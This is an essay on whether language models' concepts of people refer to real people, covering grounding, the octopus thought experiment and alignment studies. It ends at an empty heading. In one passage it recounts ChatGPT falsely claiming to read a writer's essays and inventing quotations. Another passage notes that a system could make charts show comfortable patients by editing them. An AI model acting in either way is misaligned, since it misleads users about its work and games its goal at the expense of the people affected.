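# Do language models' concepts of people refer to real people?

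## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a vast body of text written mostly by people. Suppose a hospital runs its notes through one and the program returns the sentence "The patient is in pain." A nurse takes "the patient" to mean Maria, the woman in bed four. The nurse has met Maria, and learned the word "patient" among people who fall ill and can describe their pain. The program may have received only text. Philosophers call the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it stands for *reference*, and they call the thing its *referent*. They disagree about whether a language model's concept of a person can refer to living people or only to patterns in what people have written.

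Four possible referents of "the patient" come up in the debate. Most users assume the phrase refers to an *embodied person*, a living human being who feels pain whether or not anyone records it.

The concept might instead refer to a *textual trace*, meaning anything written by or about a person, such as a chart, a biography or a string of posts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether models represent real-world entities or only "shallow" linguistic contents that don't extend beyond language. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a model detects patterns in how humans describe the world and rearranges this quoted material without ever using it to make a claim of its own. On that view, "the patient" would stand for something like Maria's chart, or for the sentences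 in which charts typically mention patients.

A *character* is a figure who exists only in a story or an exercise. Many appear in novels, medical exam questions and invented case studies. As Williams notes, people constantly talk about absent, possible and fictional things, so a word's appearance is poor evidence that its referent is nearby. If a model forms one concept from all this writing that covers both Anna Karenina and Maria, it may be a concept of figures in texts, some of whom are real.

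The last candidate is *nothing*. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends this answer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) resist it in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, but they illustrate it with an example. Ants wandering across sand happen to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence about the mathematician Peano. A passer-by can read the trail, but the ants have said nothing about Peano. A logic student who texts the same sentence has said something about Peano, even if it is false. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or the text message.

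Which of these candidates is correct matters in practice because some people hope that a model trained on human writing picks up some of the concern for people that the writing expresses. If that concern were directed at text, it would be misplaced, since a system that aimed for charts describing comfortable patients could succeed by editing the charts. Concern for characters would go wrong in another way, because a good story often needs its characters to suffer. If the model's concepts referred to living people, this misdirection would not arise, though referring to people may still fall well short of caring about them.

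### How developers make a text-trained model

Developers build language models in a fairly standard way, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes stage by stage. They begin by collecting text from books, Wikipedia, computer code and billions of web pages. They remove menus and other boilerplate, delete duplicates and try to filter out hate speech and private material. The result often runs to trillions of *tokens*, the pieces into which software cuts the text. A token may be a whole word, a fragment such as "-ing" or a punctuation mark.

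The model then turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers that fixes a position in a space of many dimensions. Its internal settings, or *weights*, start out random. Training adjusts them through *next-token prediction*, the task of guessing the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Formally, training looks for the weights Θ that make the following sum as large as possible:

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

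Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability that the model gives to that token based on the k tokens before it. For example, given "The nurse asked Maria where it", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, "hurt", and adjusts the weights slightly so that "hurt" becomes more probable in that context and the alternatives less probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this pushes tokens that occur in similar contexts towards nearby positions in the space, so that "doctor" and "physician" end up close together.

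The formula does not include Maria. A prediction counts as correct when it matches the next piece of text, even if the text is wrong about her or its author made her up. This is the main reason to doubt that the procedure could produce a concept of people at all.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, then apply *preference fine-tuning*. In the best-known form, human judges compare outputs, a separate "reward model" is trained to predict their verdicts, and further training moves the language model towards outputs that score well. Some developers now use a stronger AI model as the judge. According to one view of reference, preference fine-tuning is what ties the model's concepts to the world. How much it adds is also unclear on technical grounds. Van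 Duijn and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from the first stage, with later training only making that knowledge easier to use.

Current models also process images and use tools such as web browsers, though much of their information about people still comes from text.

### The word, the internal state and the speaker

Suppose Maria is a patient, and a model produces the sentence "The patient is in pain". Three things might refer to her: the phrase "the patient", the internal state that helped produce it, and the model itself, as a speaker. Arguments about language models often establish something about one of these and then draw a conclusion about another.

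A machine can produce words that refer to people without having any concept of a person. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes the name "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet. It still refers to him in a printed copy of the biography, and in a photocopy of a page from that copy, even if the page blew into the photocopier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* reference, because it depends on a causal chain that leads back to somebody who meant the poet. If the page contains the word "human", the photocopied word refers to human beings in the same way. But the photocopier has no concept of a human being, and it would be odd to say that it was talking about anyone.

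Reference of this sort is cheap, and a model's output words might have it while the other two questions stay open. (A model also differs from a copier in composing sentences that nobody has written before, and much of Lederman and Mahowald's paper concerns whether derivative reference survives the difference.)

An *internal state* is a pattern of activity inside the model that affects what it produces. A *concept*, here, is an internal state that the model reuses across contexts, such as when the text mentions a patient, a plumber or someone at the door. The copier has no such state. What a word refers to doesn't settle what the state behind it refers to. The word "patient" on the screen could refer to Maria because of its history in English, while the state behind it carries information only about which words tend to appear near "patient". It would then be true both that the model's output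 is about people and that its concepts are about text.

Philosophers distinguish *semantic reference*, what an expression stands for in a language, from *speaker's reference*, what a particular speaker means to pick out with it. A nurse who misreads the board and says "the patient in bed four" may mean the man she has just examined, although the phrase refers to Maria, who is in that bed. Speaker's reference seems to need intentions, and whether a model has any is a hard question. Mandelkern and Linzen set it aside at the start and ask only about words, although Lederman and Mahowald complain that their paper often moves between the two kinds of reference without comment. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, keep the two apart more strictly. When the chatbot Claude answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain, they hold that the sentence has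 its ordinary meaning and is true, but they leave open whether Claude means anything by it. They call meaning "a low bar" because an output can have it without a mind or an intention behind it.

### What reference leaves out

Reference also requires much less than understanding or consciousness. Maria's hospital wristband refers to her, though it understands nothing. This holds for internal states too. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states that represent things in the world without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Reference doesn't imply concern either. A debt collector's files refer to thousands of people, but they aren't a sign that anyone cares about those people.

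Reference makes it possible to be wrong about someone. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines as hers that she had never written. Anyone who calls those quotations fabricated is already treating the replies as being about her actual essays. Likewise, if Maria is comfortable, "The patient is in pain" is a false report about her only if "the patient" refers to her. So anyone who accuses a model of getting people wrong has to accept that at least its words can refer to those people.

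### The grounding problem

The older name for the difficulty is the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them when reading them.

Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn the language from this book alone would look up one string of characters and find only more strings to look up. Harnad thought the task difficult but not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something close to it by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese this way as a *first* language. An English dictionary would be no more help to someone who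 knew no language. "Human" leads to "person" and "person" leads back to "human being", so a reader who had never met one would not learn what either word means.

Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He had some hope for neural networks, which could learn to connect names with sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but one trained only on text has no senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a model faces a new form of Harnad's problem, which they call the *vector grounding problem*, because it relates vectors only to other vectors, just as the older programs related symbols only to other symbols.

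Part of the trouble in discussing it is that researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | An example about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it stands for | The name "Maria" and Maria herself |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The nurse's concept of Maria and her memory of Maria's face |
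| Relational | A word and other words | "Patient" and "someone under a doctor's care" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of an expression | A nurse and a doctor checking that they both mean Maria by "the patient" |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of knowledge | "Maria" and her record in the hospital database |

They conclude by elimination that only referential grounding answers the question. The database record consists of more representations, and something must still make those about Maria. When a nurse and a doctor agree on how to use "the patient", they rely on what each could already think about. The objection to relations among words is that indefinitely many networks of words could be coherent, and coherence alone does not pick out the one that fits the actual world.

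Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that rich links between one representation and another do not by themselves make any of them about Maria. They use a thought experiment to make this case against sensorimotor grounding, which looks like the strongest rival because a remembered face seems much closer to Maria than a definition does. Engineers fit millions of people at birth with an implant that records everything they sense and every movement they make, then train a network to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that these recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does. The network would link the word "patient" to faces, voices and the feel of a hand, but its training would still consist of predicting records of other people's encounters, much as a language model predicts text.

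Cojocariu (2026), a critic, argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but he accepts that only referential grounding, of the five kinds, bears on it. The peer-reviewed version of the original paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), also keeps the claim that only referential grounding is relevant.

Harnad also agrees that the connection between words and their referents is what matters. His objection, in a blog post titled *Vector Grounding?* (2023), concerns what that connection requires. He holds that a word is directly grounded when its user can recognise and handle the thing it stands for. In his view, around a thousand words grounded in this way would be enough to define the rest of the dictionary, but those thousand cannot themselves be grounded through other words. The elimination argument gives good reason to think that a memory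 of Maria's face cannot on its own explain how a thought comes to be about her, but it does not refute Harnad, because it leaves open whether a system that has never perceived anyone could have thoughts about her.

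## The view that text alone cannot reach people

Harnad's dictionary problem became an argument about language models in 2020, when the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however much text it receives. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that they wrote the paper after Koller suggested using peer-reviewed research to settle arguments on Twitter with people who insisted that models understood language, but the arguments continued. If Bender and Koller are right, a text-trained model can use the word "patient" fluently without anything that connects the word to Maria.

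### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E contains the expressions of a language. I contains *communicative intents*, the purposes for which people speak, such as informing someone, asking for something or keeping someone company. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding means getting from e to i. Suppose a nurse tells a doctor about Maria, "The patient is in pain." The intent may be to get Maria a stronger painkiller. The sentence doesn't mention painkillers, but the doctor can work out the request from the situation.

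The doctor also relies on what the words mean in English generally, which calls for another relation:

C ⊆ E × S

S contains *conventional meanings*. An expression's conventional meaning is what stays the same across all its uses. Bender and Koller leave open what conventional meanings are, but they require some way of interpreting them, such as testing whether a sentence is true of the world. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits their intent. The listener recovers that meaning, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent.

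The difference between what a phrase conventionally means and what a speaker means by it can determine whether the phrase refers to a person. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." A China trip is conventionally a journey, but this speaker means somebody who has been on one. Both kinds of meaning connect expressions to things that are not expressions, while a body of text supplies only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that text gives a learner too little signal to work out either kind.

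### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, end up alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices which words turn up in similar contexts. According to Bender and Koller, O still would not know what the words refer to, and could not pick out the thing a word stands for from a row of physical objects.

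O then grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works well while the conversation is small talk, because messages about how the day went mostly help pass the evenings, and a reply only needs to fit what came before. O's fluent chat is therefore poor evidence that it understands anything.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the device. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well accept it. If so, Bender and Koller say, it is only because A assumes that anyone who writes English has something to say, and reads a meaning into the reply.

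Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. A stock reply would not help, because a good answer requires connecting the words "bear" and "sticks" to real things and reasoning about them, which O cannot do. A would then discover the deception, if A survived.

The story combines three separate claims: that O cannot learn what the words mean, that O could not pick out a coconut among physical objects, and that A will eventually find O out. In the hospital example, a pharmacist who has filled Maria's prescriptions for years without meeting her could not find her on the ward, but can still ask the nurse how Maria is. So being unable to pick someone out does not by itself show that one cannot refer to them. The view that people inherit reference from one another offers an explanation of how the pharmacist can refer to Maria. Whether the nurse would notice if a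 machine took over the pharmacist's side of the correspondence depends on the nurse's ability to detect the change as well as on the machine.

### Testing the premises

Without the octopus, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model receives only form in training.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out what it is related to.
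4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill raised an early objection to the definition of meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that the octopus test assumes what it needs to prove, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has a meaning but no object to point at. A postage stamp could be a barcode, a chip inside the envelope or a sheet of glass, so nobody learns what "stamp" means by surveying stamps. Piantadosi and Hill say that a word's meaning depends on its *conceptual role*, its relations to other concepts. A stamp is something people buy and attach to a letter so that it gets delivered. A model could learn a good deal of this from text. It could also learn that people have parents, make promises and feel pain, and on this view it would then have part of the meaning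 of "person". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual role theories have traditionally required sensitivity to which thoughts follow from which, as well as similarity between concepts.

This is a reasonable objection to a thesis about meaning in general. It is less useful for deciding whether a model's concept refers to people, because Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. A model might have most of the meaning of "patient" in their sense while the question about Maria remained unanswered. They do say that the right relations between concepts allow one to determine reference, but that requires a further argument that the structure of language is enough.

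Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings, so their premise that models receive only form is true by definition. This definition also narrows their conclusion. They say their argument does not apply to systems trained on data that specify how one text bears on another, such as reading comprehension tests, and they accept that adding photographs or records of interaction could allow a system to learn some meaning. Most current chatbots have had extra training of this sort.

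It is also hard to say where form ends and meaning begins. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They say it could not learn what programs do, because it never sees one run. They concede that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input, but say a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, the language researcher Julian Michael (2020) denies that it would need special equipment. A typical unit test names a function and an input and then gives the answer, so predicting the next token means working out what the function returns.

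Michael seems right about Java, but the example works because a program's output can be text. A text can contain only further descriptions of Maria, not Maria herself, and the two sides disagree about whether descriptions are enough.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the premise that form carries too little information. Bender and Koller support it partly with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds in brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from recordings. Toddlers learned a new word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. These findings count against the idea that children learn a language just by hearing it. They are weaker evidence about machines, which receive far more language than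 any child. Television also pairs speech with pictures, so it isn't pure form. The children lacked somebody to interact with, which suggests that people matter to human language learning as partners and not only as things to talk about.

Michael disputes the inference from "the meaning is not in the data" to "the meaning cannot be learned". Statistical methods often recover hidden variables that never appear in the data, and these then only need to be matched to the real ones. He imagines that O has worked out how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these qualities are. Once O comes ashore and A demonstrates each quality, O can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

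Bender accepted some of this. Michael reports that, in an online discussion at the conference where the paper appeared, she agreed that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way. After that concession, the premise is only that text cannot supply the toehold. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, doubts even this. He compares O to early astronomers, who tried to predict how the stars and planets would appear to move without knowing why they moved that way. He suggests that O could consider every theory of the world above the sea that would explain the messages and settle on the simplest, and he sees no clear reason to think this impossible. The comparison is helpful but a little generous to O, because the astronomers could see the planets whose motions they were explaining.

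Michael finds some merit in the argument. He says that a model that answers factual questions might be storing facts, but one could equally describe it as storing what encyclopedias tend to report or what people commonly believe. These overlap but are not the same, and he sees no reason to think that a model distinguishes them. Likewise, if charts tend to understate pain, there is no evident reason to think that a model trained on them represents Maria's pain rather than the usual entry.

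### The prediction and its record

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested their bear example on GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year. They gave it a plea for help from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only a few sticks. It returned "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the plea into a story in which a survivalist was about to answer, and published the first five continuations. One advised punching the bear and running to the store. Others suggested holding the sticks overhead until fear disappeared, or strapping them to one's chest. When given "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not do the sum and that, they would argue, neither could "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

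The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it some of the same prompts, and Michael reports that it got the sums right and produced reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was not very impressed by the advice, because Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully and GPT-3 might have been approximately reproducing official guidance on wildlife. But he also thought the original trial was unfair, because GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a page that begins with a man shouting about a bear doesn't necessarily go on to give sound advice.

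Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, had a similar surprise. He told Quanta Magazine that he set out to expose GPT-3 as a "party trick" by giving it logic questions, and then had to tell his group he was wrong. Current chatbots easily answer both the sum and the bear question. Leading models also reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* calls the octopus argument empirically false, even for models trained on text alone.

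One could still defend the prediction, because Koller, as quoted by Michael, said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had only form, but not when. A defender could also credit the success of today's chatbots to their additional training, but that doesn't apply to the original GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller chose the sum and the bear as requests that would reveal the problem, and neither request does so any longer.

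The claims that O cannot learn meanings and cannot pick out a coconut may still be true. Bender and Koller argued that O would fail in conversation because it hadn't learned meanings. If a model doesn't fail, one can conclude either that it learned meanings after all or that a system can converse well without them. Bender had allowed for the second possibility. In the conference discussion, she said the story was meant to show what O's input lacks, and that whether O could fool A was not really the point. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people think models have passed Turing's test but still deny that they are intelligent. They follow the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book. A typed conversation doesn't test the claim about the coconut, because a text-only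 model has no camera and nobody asks it to fetch anything.

This defense weakens the argument, because the bear example was meant to make the missing ingredient visible. If a model gives good advice about bears, the advice doesn't depend on that ingredient, and the claim that anything is missing rests entirely on the disputed premise about how much information form carries.

Neither author has abandoned this view. Bender (2024) repeats that a language model captures the distribution of word forms in text, which offers clues to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". In the lecture abstract *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) grants that models seem to encode unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world, but still holds that the way developers train them cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding. A model could fall well short of human-level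 understanding and still have a concept that refers to people.

In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of language researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The octopus thought experiment has become a common reference in the field. In *Linguistics and Language Models*, Rogers, Schneider and Webber list a working group on "post-cephalopod" language understanding at a seminar in July 2025.

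### Whether people are an easier case than coconuts

The story is about coconuts, ropes and bears, none of which O has encountered. O has never seen a person either, but people send every message it receives. Whenever A or B writes, the writer affects the signal, whatever the subject, while a coconut affects it only when one of them mentions it.

O therefore has a kind of evidence about the senders that it lacks about coconuts. It can learn about coconuts only from what A and B say, but it can also learn about A from how A writes, such as when the messages stop each night or how short they become when something is wrong. Piantadosi and Hill make the related argument that training text contains clues to human concepts because human concepts generated it, just as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity because gravity generated them. By this reasoning, text is evidence about its writers'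 minds, and about coconuts only through those minds.

O might even start connecting words to the world through the senders themselves. Guerzhoy asks his students how O could use the tides to work out which words have to do with tides. O could find similar clues about A in the timing and length of the messages. "Sorry, I fell asleep" arrives after a long silence, and "I'll be quick" comes before a short message. With enough of these clues, O might connect the word "I" with whoever is sending. Once O has cut the cable, A responds to what O writes, so O can test guesses about communicative intents, at least A's, although Bender and Koller say it has no means of doing so.

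A defender of the argument has two good replies. First, the telegraph key also helps produce every signal, but nobody would conclude that O's concepts refer to telegraph keys, so something can help produce a signal without being what the signal refers to. Second, O learns to follow a source of messages with certain habits, and it can't tell from the pulses whether that source has a body. A machine with the same habits would fit what O has learned equally well. The story contains a case like this, since A still believes that B is at the other end after O has taken over.

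The defender can add that O has advantages a language model lacks. An octopus that feels lonely and pretends to be B already thinks of B as someone, whereas a model begins with random weights. O follows two regular correspondents and can time their messages, while a model gets pages from many writers, which developers have cleaned, cut up and mixed together. In next-token training, no writer ever answers the model. Some traces of the senders remain, such as bylines, usernames and apologies for a late reply, but they are much weaker evidence than what O gets from the cable.

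Another difficulty is that people have this advantage only as writers. The nurse wrote Maria's chart, so Maria gets into the text the same way the coconut does, because somebody mentioned her. The same is true of babies, people who cannot write, and most people who have ever lived.

Michael's lavender example suggests a reply for someone who thinks "person" is an easier case than "coconut". If O has some concept of what a sender is, and the messages describe Maria as the same kind of thing, someone who talks and sleeps and gets frightened, that concept could extend from the nurse to Maria. It could not extend to coconuts this way, because coconuts have so little in common with senders. "Person" does then look like the easier case, provided that O's concept is of A and not merely of A's style of writing. Eavesdropping gives O little reason to distinguish the two, because either would be enough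 to predict the next message.

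## The view that the structure of language is enough

If every name were erased from a map of the London Underground, someone with a list of which real stations connect to which could put most of the names back. They wouldn't need anyone to point at a station, because few stations have the same pattern of connections as, say, Oxford Circus.

On the structural view, text gives a language model something like this map. Writers all live in the same world, and its structure affects what they write. Nurses treat patients, parents are older than their children, and people who died in 1650 did not own telephones. Facts like these influence which words occur together, so a model that predicts text well has to learn many of them. The relations among its internal states then mirror relations among things. In the strongest version of the view, a concept's position in this structure determines its referent,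 so the concept "human" refers to human beings because only they are related to parents, promises, hospitals and pain in the way that this concept is related to the concepts of those things.

This claim is stronger than Piantadosi and Hill's view that a model could have much of a word's meaning without its reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many networks of words could be coherent, but a defender can reply that far fewer would also match the world.

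### Søgaard's radio

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that a system could probably learn what words refer to from raw text. He imagines a radio learning the colour words. It is tuned to a talk station and has a built-in language model and a camera that records a single pixel. In the broadcasts, "violet" and "purple" appear in very similar contexts, while the contexts of "yellow" and "turquoise" differ more. After years of this input, the model has arranged the colour words almost exactly as people perceive the colours. The camera supplies a second arrangement, of pixel values. By aligning the two arrangements, the radio can work out which word goes with which colour without being told. Søgaard grants that this would fail if the colour words were spaced evenly over a sphere, because the two arrangements would then fit together in several ways.

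Søgaard expects such matches because people use language to talk about the same fairly stable world. There is a precedent in machine translation, where software can match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary, often with a precision above 85 per cent. He is arguing against a variant of the octopus test in which Bender and Koller give a system a body of text and an unconnected set of photographs, then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. If software can match the words to the pictures without help, Søgaard says, their argument fails.

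But the radio has a camera. The story shows how a system with some access to colours could find the referents of its words, but not that the words in its language model referred to colours before the camera was switched on. A model trained only on text is in the same position as the radio before it had the use of its camera.

### How closely language matches the world

The argument holds only if the match exists, and researchers have tested this in several ways. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) used parts of the world that can be written as text. They represented directions with grids of zeros containing a single 1, and colours with RGB codes, the three numbers that a screen uses to produce a colour. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples from one part of a domain, such as shades of red, and tested the models on another part, such as shades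 of blue.

The web is full of tables that pair colour names with codes, so a model might have memorised them. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, so that "red" went with the code for some other colour but the relations among the colours stayed the same. As a control, they also assigned the names at random. The table gives the percentage of cases in which one of GPT-3's three attempts was right.

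| Domain | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 64 | 65 | 21 |
| Compass directions | 60 | 61 | 9 |
| Colours | 34 | 36 | 13 |

The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The smaller GPT-2 models also did little better in the true world than in the random one. Still, GPT-3's results are hard to explain by memorisation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could not explain its success in rotated worlds, and that the model had learned the structure of colour space.

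That seems right, but it also shows that the structure of language doesn't determine which colours the words refer to. GPT-3 did as well when "red" stood for the wrong colour as when it stood for red. What it had learned from text fitted each assignment of words to colours equally well, and only the examples in the prompt determined which assignment applied.

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, a group that includes Søgaard, compared text-only language models with models that had learned from images. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They then looked for the matrix Ω that best turns the first set of vectors, A, into the second, B:

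Ω = argmin ‖RA − B‖, where RᵀR = I

The condition on R allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged, so the procedure can succeed only if the two sets already have a similar shape. Li and colleagues fitted Ω on 70 per cent of the concepts and tested whether it could match each of the rest to the right word among 79,059 candidates. With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest hundred 64 per cent of the time and was the nearest about 5 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the words, the 64 per cent fell to about 0.1 per cent. Larger language models matched better. The best vision models had learned from labelled categories, which may have helped. Models trained on images without labels did worse, but Li and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence because nothing in their training came from language.

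This method still needs thousands of matched pairs to fit the rotation, and Bender could call those a toehold. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did without them. Their software received only a table X of how similar each class of pictures was to every other class, and a table Y of the same kind for words. It searched for the assignment π of words to pictures that brought the tables closest together:

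π* = argmin Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

Here l measures how much two entries differ. With ten everyday classes, such as cats and airplanes but not people, the best vision model reached 80 per cent accuracy on one dataset and 100 per cent on another. Guessing would give 10 per cent on either. Accuracy fell with larger sets of classes, even though Schnaus and colleagues had selected classes that matched well. When software also had to sort the pictures into classes, the best result was 51 per cent. Schnaus and colleagues think that abstract concepts such as "freedom of speech" are very unlikely to match this way, and like Søgaard they name symmetry as a problem.

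### Shared neighbourhoods, but not a shared map

Much of this research now concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If this were true, a text-only model would come to represent people in much the same way as a model trained on images of them. Later work has supported only a weaker version of the hypothesis.

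One difficulty is that large networks can look alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. The paper measures both effects by shuffling which caption goes with which image, then corrects for them. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. On a measure of shared *neighbours* (which items lie closest to which), the correlation stayed near 0.85. So better language models do match vision models more closely in which items lie near each other, but there is little evidence that the overall layouts converge. *What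 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the shared relations extend beyond close neighbours, although the match in actual distances was again much weaker.

Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. The overlap averaged 13.5 per cent in a collection of 1,024 pairs, the size used in the original study, but 0.8 per cent in a collection of 15 million. It fell far less for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models. In a small collection, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, given a picture of a car and its caption, the vision model may find another car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same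 make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the detail differently. This weakens the hope that structure could lead from a concept to a particular person. Structure might show that a concept is of a human being without distinguishing Maria from the woman in the next bed.

Some of the resemblance may not come from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares language models with one another and finds that untrained networks scored higher on similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so part of the match reflects a shared design. These scores are themselves suspect, because Gröger and colleagues found that model size inflates this measure.

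The most favourable recent result comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which includes an intervention as well as a similarity score. The paper assigns each word the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely lines up these directions between language and vision models. Researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the internal representation of one image region in a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object named in the model's output for that region, but not for other regions. The result is good evidence that structure learned from text can be applied to images, although the receiving model had also learned from text.

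### Placing historical figures in time

Results about people are rarer. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that a linear formula, called a *probe*, could estimate the dates of historical figures from the internal states of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They took this as a sign that the model had more than superficial statistics about words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied the same test to much simpler representations, with no network processing the names. Each person has one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words around links to that person's Wikipedia article and from the articles it is linked with.

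For people who had such a list, the probe explained 80 per cent of the variation in year of death, compared with 82 per cent when it used the smallest Llama-2 model. The typical error was 109 years for the lists and 84 for Llama-2. In both cases, the probe mostly sorted people into the right century. Within a century, the predicted order was almost unrelated to the real one, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.12. Barenholtz suggests that writers describe people in the vocabulary of their era, so contemporaries end up close together without anything like a timeline.

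Barenholtz found something similar for pain. Averaging fixed word vectors was enough to tell sentences about painful situations from matched sentences about fear, other bad feelings or neutral events. With this method, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control about 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for 25 language models. The language models were also much better at telling pain from intense positive experiences. Barenholtz argues that reading a property off a language model can't show that it has a model of the world, though he doesn't conclude that it lacks one.

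A defender of the structural view can welcome all this, since it confirms that relations among words carry information about relations among people. But they carry the same information about documents. A biography of someone who died in 1650 is full of words associated with that period, so numbers that sort people by century also sort their biographies by century. The probe cannot show whether the numbers are about the people or the documents.

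### Newman's objection

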